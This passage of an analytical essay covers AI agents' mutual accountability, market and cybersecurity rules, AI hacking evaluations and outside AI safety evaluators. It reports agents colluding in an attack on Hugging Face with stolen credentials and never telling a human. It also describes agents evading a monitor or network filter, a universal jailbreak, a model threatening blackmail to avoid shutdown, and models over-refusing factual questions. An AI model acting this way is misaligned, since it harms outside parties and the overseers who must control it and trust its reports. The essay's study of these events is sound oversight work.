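Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. This comparison is better than counting all of the 500 or so agents that stayed out as objectors, because some of them had probably stopped running by then.

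Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Others may have refused too, since the investigators ran some of their searches on only 10 to 30 records. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Many others noticed that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

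The agents did sometimes restrain each other. One asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it, known on the board as 38148C, still contributed a great deal to the attack and had earlier made one of the discoveries that helped start it.

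None of the agents reported the attack to a human. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone to what other agents were doing. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead. One of these agents had found a private key exposed in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it was appealing to the group that was carrying out the attack.

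This result is evidence against the idea that agents will expose each other spontaneously. It doesn't test Brin's scheme, because nobody had offered these agents a reward for exposing misconduct. They also all came from OpenAI. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took instructions from each other so readily.

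The case fits Drexler's conditions better. There were many agents, but they had similar origins, could communicate freely and kept a shared record of their work. In the earlier example with families of models, 1,200 agents from two families would offer about as much protection as two independent systems. The agents also had little to compete over. Each had its own task, but a general way to fool the scorer would help them all. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

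Most of the records were very long, so the investigators had to rely on AI for much of their analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review this, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that the analysts had lied, but they couldn't rule it out, so the search may have missed agents that considered reporting.

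Still, these copies of GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and found many examples of misconduct by other agents, including copies of the same model. They did so because people had told them to investigate and given them someone to report to, whereas the agents in the attack had no such instructions and no one to report to.

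## Does mutual checking escalate, and can rules stop it?

Even if AI agents had good reason to report each other, they might put more and more effort into hiding and detecting misconduct without becoming more honest. Nobody has tried Brin's scheme, so there is no direct evidence. But automated systems have competed for years on stock exchanges and in computer security, and people have tried to restrain both with rules. Trading programs compete for the same profits but don't check each other, so they mainly show what a race for speed costs. Computer security is closer to mutual checking, because one side looks for weaknesses that the other tries to remove.

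### A race measured in microseconds

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. A firm's offer to sell shares at a fixed price stays open until someone accepts it or the firm cancels it. If news makes the shares worth more, other traders rush to buy at the old price while the firm rushes to cancel. They may all see the news at the same moment, so a faster connection or chip is enough to win. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

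These races are hard to study because ordinary market data omit the losers' failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by obtaining every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, for the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. For the 100 largest companies, they found an average of 537 races a day in each company's shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). These races made up about 22 percent of trading volume.

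The average race was worth only about £2, but the races in each company's shares added up to roughly £1,000 a day. Race profits came to about £42 for every £1 million traded. Firms that post offers expect to lose some of these races, so they charge everyone slightly more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from a few weeks of London data, so it is much less certain than the count of races.

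This contest fits the definition of an arms race well. Firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space on rooftops beside exchanges because their rivals do, and somebody still wins each race by a few microseconds. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides, notes that the race doesn't eliminate the profits. However, Aquilina and colleagues also credit the wider move to electronic markets with making trading cheaper. The waste comes from one kind of competition within those markets, and a rule might remove that kind without removing the rest.

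### Making ten microseconds almost worthless

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose such a rule, which they call frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price.

Suppose a firm offers 1,000 shares at £10.00, and news makes each share worth £10.02. Ada's order reaches the exchange ten microseconds before Ben's. If the exchange handles orders one at a time, Ada buys all the shares and gains £20, while Ben gets nothing. Ben then has a reason to buy a connection that is eleven microseconds faster, and Ada has a reason to respond by speeding up hers.

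With an auction every tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, Ada's lead matters only if an auction closes in the ten microseconds between her order and Ben's. That happens once in 10,000 times, so her lead is worth an average of 0.2 pence instead of £20. The rest of the time, both orders enter the same auction and the higher price wins. If Ada bids £10.01, Ben can bid £10.015, and their competition pushes the price towards £10.02, which benefits the seller. The seller also usually has time to withdraw the offer.

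The rule also puts careful trading agents at less of a disadvantage. An agent that takes one millisecond to check each order against its owner's limits would lose nearly every race in a continuous market, but it would miss only about one auction in 100.

The theory is better than the practical record. In 2021, Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators about what rules, if any, to impose. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers close to their own, so they have a reason to keep speed valuable. Taiwan's stock exchange already used batch auctions, held every few seconds, but replaced them with continuous trading in March 2020. Shorter intervals might have been more attractive.

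### When programs outrun the people watching them

Speed can also turn an ordinary mistake into a disaster before anyone understands it. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish and colleagues argued that batch auctions would probably make markets less vulnerable to small "flash crashes", in which prices collapse and recover within moments.

The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large American companies was already down more than 300 points that day when it fell about 600 more in five minutes. It regained most of those 600 points within 20 minutes. American regulators later traced the crash to a fund selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold faster when trading was heavier, regardless of price.

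High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and resold them to each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program responded to the extra trading by selling even faster. American prosecutors later blamed a London trader who had placed orders he meant to cancel, so the fund's sale may not have been the only cause.

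The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover, although the exchange didn't yet know what had gone wrong. Stock exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, including sales of shares in large companies for a penny each.

In June 2010, American stock exchanges began to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. They later added price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. These rules contain some crashes but can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts, many of them on funds that hold baskets of shares. The halts made it harder for traders to bring the funds' prices back into line with the value of those shares.

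A halt also works poorly against a fault that doesn't move any single price far enough to trigger it. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Its engineers had installed new software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders activated an old function that kept sending new orders without tracking whether earlier ones had been filled. Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Exchanges cancelled its trades in only six of those stocks.

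An owner rule, the market access rule, should have stopped this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted it in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, and to block any that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a working limit of $100 million would have stopped the program in under a minute.

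The market access rule was already in force, but Knight's checks were inadequate. In 2013, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost. A larger fine might have made little difference, because fines deter a company only if it recognises the risk it is taking. An inspector who tested Knight's controls before the accident could have helped more.

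The two rules complement each other because a halt can stop every program at once, but only after damage is visible, while the market access rule can stop a faulty order before it does any damage. The market access rule relies on each broker to build a check that works.

### What it costs to attack and defend

In cybersecurity, people often ask whether attack or defence has the advantage. The offence-defence balance is the amount of resources needed to attack relative to the amount needed to defend against that attack.

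Suppose an attack costs $100 and blocking it costs $20. The defender can match each new attack for less money, so the attacker will probably give up first. If blocking the attack costs $500 instead, the defender will fall behind. Now suppose AI makes both attack and defence ten times cheaper. The ratio between their costs stays the same, but an attack that would earn only $50 now costs $10 and becomes worth making, so there may be many more attacks.

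The balance also depends on how thoroughly defenders do their work. For example, suppose a program has 20 flaws. The defender fixes each one with a 90 percent chance, and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw that remains. The chance that the attacker gets in through at least one flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)²⁰, or about 64 percent.

If the defender fixes 99 percent of the flaws, this falls to about 10 percent. The program is well protected only when the defender fixes nearly all of its flaws. A defender who can run the attacker's own tool first may do even better, since both will tend to find the same flaws.

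Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that AI currently favours attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He says an attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and usually loses little when it fails. A defending program may never get a signal showing whether it prevented an attack, and a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Defenders therefore need people to approve actions that attackers can automate.

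### Contests with a scorekeeper

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has twice held contests for automated security systems, with very different rules. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven programs attacked each other and defended themselves without human help. The organisers supplied simplified software with hidden flaws, ran it on their own machines and kept score.

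In each round, a team's score for a piece of software was

availability × security × attack.

Availability ranged from 0 to 100 and measured how well the software still worked. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if one did. Attack rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the team broke into. A team that attacked nobody but kept its software secure and fully working got 100 × 2 × 1 = 200, or 100 if a rival broke in. If its repair kept rivals out but halved availability, it got 50 × 2 × 1 = 100, the same as if a rival had broken in. The team also lost a round of availability whenever it installed a repair. The rule therefore penalized the harmful repairs that worry Chismon.

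Deception was still possible. The organisers let teams see their rivals' repaired software, so a team could copy a good repair. Shellphish, which finished third, hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in its repairs in case a rival used them. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize even though it stopped working properly partway through, then finished last in a contest against human teams. This is old evidence about what programs can do, but the backdoors show that sharing a defence can create another way to attack.

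DARPA changed the task for its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams' systems looked for flaws in real open-source software and tried to repair them, instead of attacking each other. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning team's system, says the final had three unscored rounds and then one scored round in an isolated environment. The scoring favoured repairing flaws over only finding them and penalised late or inaccurate work.

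By the end of the August 2025 final, the seven systems had together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. The finalists had to publish their systems, so defenders elsewhere could use them.

This is good evidence that rules can turn competition towards useful work. A team could win $4 million by repairing software that many others relied on, so the organisers didn't need to make the teams less ambitious. But every team had chosen to enter, and none could earn more by ignoring the scorekeeper. A criminal who finds a flaw in such software may gain more by selling or exploiting it.

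### How fast attack is improving

Estimates of AI hacking ability have changed quickly since that final. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. That raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times.

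AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, outpaced both trends. The estimate uses only six tasks lasting eight hours or more, and the newest models solved almost all of them, so it can't measure their abilities precisely. AISI's whole-network tests at that point also used only small networks with no active defences.

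AISI later built Zero Energy, a much harder simulated company network with no planted route in. It spent five months on the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had succeeded in every completed run.

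| Model | Successful runs | Typical (median) time | Typical (median) cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The cost of a successful attack fell by about 61 percent from one Astra model to the next. The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

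But Zero Energy made some things easier than they would be in a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. One important Windows protection was off. The network ran automatic security software, but no human or AI defender responded to the attack, so the test measured how well a model attacks a network that no one is actively defending.

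Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but success at evading detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent. The evasion scores suggest that active monitoring is still useful, although they come from one company's tests. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That seems to contradict AISI's result, but "hardened" can mean different things, and AISI's network had the gaps just described.

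There is less good evidence about AI defence in 2026. Martin reported that by September, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates for several months without a comparable rise in attacks. This was encouraging for defence, but by late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks used old weaknesses, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent.

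That is close to the invented example in which cheaper attacks become more common even though the balance between attack and defence stays the same. It also means many defenders could improve their position by using repairs that already exist. The NCSC's annual report, summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and stolen or misused accounts. None of these results shows whether AI attackers and AI defenders would keep escalating if they faced each other continuously.

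### The open internet has no closing bell

Stock exchanges and contest organisers have powers that nobody has over the internet as a whole. An exchange can halt all trading on its market and cancel trades afterwards. Nobody can pause all hacking, even for five seconds, or undo a data theft once the thief has seen the data.

A single organisation can still disconnect its own systems. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down as a precaution after an attack in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reported that they were still down several days later. The government did not explain what part AI had played in the attack. A local shutdown may limit the damage, but it also cuts the public off from the services and doesn't stop the attacker from trying other targets.

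The market access rule has a closer equivalent. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, much as a broker can block an order. But this works only while attackers need the company's model. The NCSC expects openly downloadable models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because they trail the leading models by about four to six months.

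Even a test arena may not contain the agents inside it. OpenAI's agents broke out of one when they attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, AISI reported that its own agents, given internet access for a hacking test, had used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added monitoring during each run. AISI could do this because it controlled the computers the agents ran on, but it has no such control over an agent that a criminal runs on rented machines in another country.

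## Do rules and outside evaluators hold up under competitive pressure?

AISI doesn't sell AI models, so it could pause its riskiest tests without losing customers, but a company that stops work on a model may fall months behind its rivals. Safety promises are easy to keep when they don't slow a company down, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where keeping one would have put the company at a disadvantage.

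### Promises that became expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties the release of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards, arranged in numbered levels. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It reached level 3 in May 2025 with Claude 4 Opus, which its testers thought might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy then in force still lacked part of the promised definition, the tests that would warn that a model was approaching level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the new one did set capability thresholds for level 4.

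OpenAI pledged to devote at least 20 percent of its computing power to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said the company had not kept it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman then reaffirmed the pledge, but outsiders could not easily check how OpenAI divided its computing power.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

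The argument for this exception is serious, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when the old pledge would have been most valuable, because the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the least care in a close race.

In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Amodei gives no reason to think he would find this out in time.

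### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, both companies stopped some of their work. Much of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

| Company | What it stopped | What had happened | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for products | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks |
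| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
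| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Shelved |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to the agent that got past the filter on 20 September. The Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

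OpenAI's decision to shelve an unreleased model, based on its own internal tests, is the best evidence that a company will accept a commercial loss for safety. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) appeared within a week of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5, so OpenAI was holding back a product while its closest rival sold a new one.

The other pauses are weaker evidence because they followed accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has good business reasons to stop for a while. These pauses show that companies will interrupt work after a visible failure, but not that they would stop because of a danger only their own staff could see. OpenAI alone would judge when its September pause should end.

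There is little sign that releases across the industry slowed for long. Some individual projects were delayed, and in November the Associated Press reported that Anthropic had put off training its latest model over safety concerns. But by 1 December, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had said in September that it would keep training and releasing frontier models while outside evaluators worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

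### An accord without a penalty

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Their companies agreed to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

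Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It is voluntary, so no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. In the example of North and South, the fine F is zero, so catching more breaches changes nothing unless customers, staff or investors react. California's government has stronger tools, and in November it sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

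The accord may still have had some effect. When OpenAI announced outside assessments in November, it said that they supported its commitments under the accord. But on 12 September Altman had gone further than the accord, promising that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the November announcement did not mention this pledge. A weak promise that everyone has signed can make it easier for a company to drop a stronger one it made alone.

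### What an evaluator inside the company can do

An outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff. If a company promises a month of testing before its staff use a new model and then cuts it to a week, someone who can read the test records can tell, but an outsider who receives the model later can't.

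However, an embedded evaluator can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. The evaluator's influence comes from what it can publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Even that power may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

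Team size is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and would leave some of the company's work unreviewed.

A small team of evaluators can still be useful if it chooses what to examine. Suppose a company does 200 training runs in a year and breaks a safety commitment in 10 of them. Evaluators who pick 20 runs at random and can recognise a breach will find at least one about 66 percent of the time. That is more than the 50 percent needed for a fine of 2 to deter haste in the North and South example. If the company picks the 20 runs, it can leave out all 10 breaches, and the evaluators will find none.

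### The terms Anthropic offered

In September, Anthropic's Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said something similar. Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

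Its update on independent evaluators followed on 15 October. Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic's staff may otherwise talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

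METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a good compromise because it protects Anthropic's secrets without letting the company hide that it made redactions.

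The arrangement is the highest of three tiers, and METR was the only evaluator in it at the time. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval but receive less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, started there by reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

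In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described informal pilot tests with AI companies and said it did not yet have formal arrangements for access.

### The terms OpenAI offered

OpenAI had let outside evaluators in before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

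Two evaluators found a lot in three weeks, but little of it may reach the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the repairs.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, each with a separate subject.

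| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
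| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks and can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These are substantial projects. Apollo, for instance, has a team of six working for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

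Assessors still have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

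The rule on staff interviews could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a safety test short. If Apollo can't find a record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and that this limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what was missing.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main reason for having embedded evaluators. An expert study of one training run can improve that run without showing whether the company followed its rules in the others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

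### Who chooses and who pays

A company that chooses its own evaluator can avoid a strict one, as the Gujarat factories could. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

Anthropic's first choice, in September, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two companies had also announced a joint business group the previous December, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

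On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to a frontier company, have other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because it sells AI products with Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this affected its judgement, but a harsh report could put that business at risk.

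METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives. It does depend on them for access to unreleased models and free use of AI products, and has disclosed that these encourage "a cordial relationship". It shares a research centre with staff from some AI companies, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR. The field is so small that a rule against all such links would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

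An evaluator's record is a better test of its independence than its close ties to a company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR's close ties to Anthropic did not stop it from making this criticism in public. It may still be gentler elsewhere, and it has reason to worry about losing access if it becomes too unwelcome.

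### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also tell an evaluator where to look, if they feel safe doing so. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing company secrets. Wang said the message to the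 remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outsiders could be next.

OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it would continue to work with outside assessors.

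OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. It may have had good grounds, since staff at a company that opens its records to evaluators must still keep some secrets. But whichever account is true, employees have learned that contact with an evaluator can be risky, and Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak. Clear written limits would help. Anthropic's staff at least know which categories of information they must withhold from METR. METR has also proposed private interviews with staff, which would make it harder for managers to find out who said what.

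### What the tests can show

Even fully independent evaluators need time, and competition shortens the time they get. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to test it in five business days and received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to the report on KPBS.

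A rushed schedule can also leave repairs unchecked. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI had no duty to wait until AISI could.

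Even with more time, evaluators would rule out common faults much more reliably than rare ones. A model that misbehaves in 0.3 percent of cases would still pass all of 1,000 tests about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If customers then gave it ten million tasks, it would misbehave in about 30,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them.

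Tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are. In a July 2025 report, AISI criticised many tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

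The evaluators still see some value in their work. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Evaluations can support a decision to delay a release better than they can prove that a release is safe.

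### Rivals as referees

Other AI companies have the expertise and computing power that small evaluators lack, and a commercial reason to find each other's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards to let the other's tests run. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*.

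Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. These refusals reduced false answers but made the models less useful. Each company published criticism of the other and accepted criticism in return, which is the closest frontier developers have come to Brin's reciprocal accountability.

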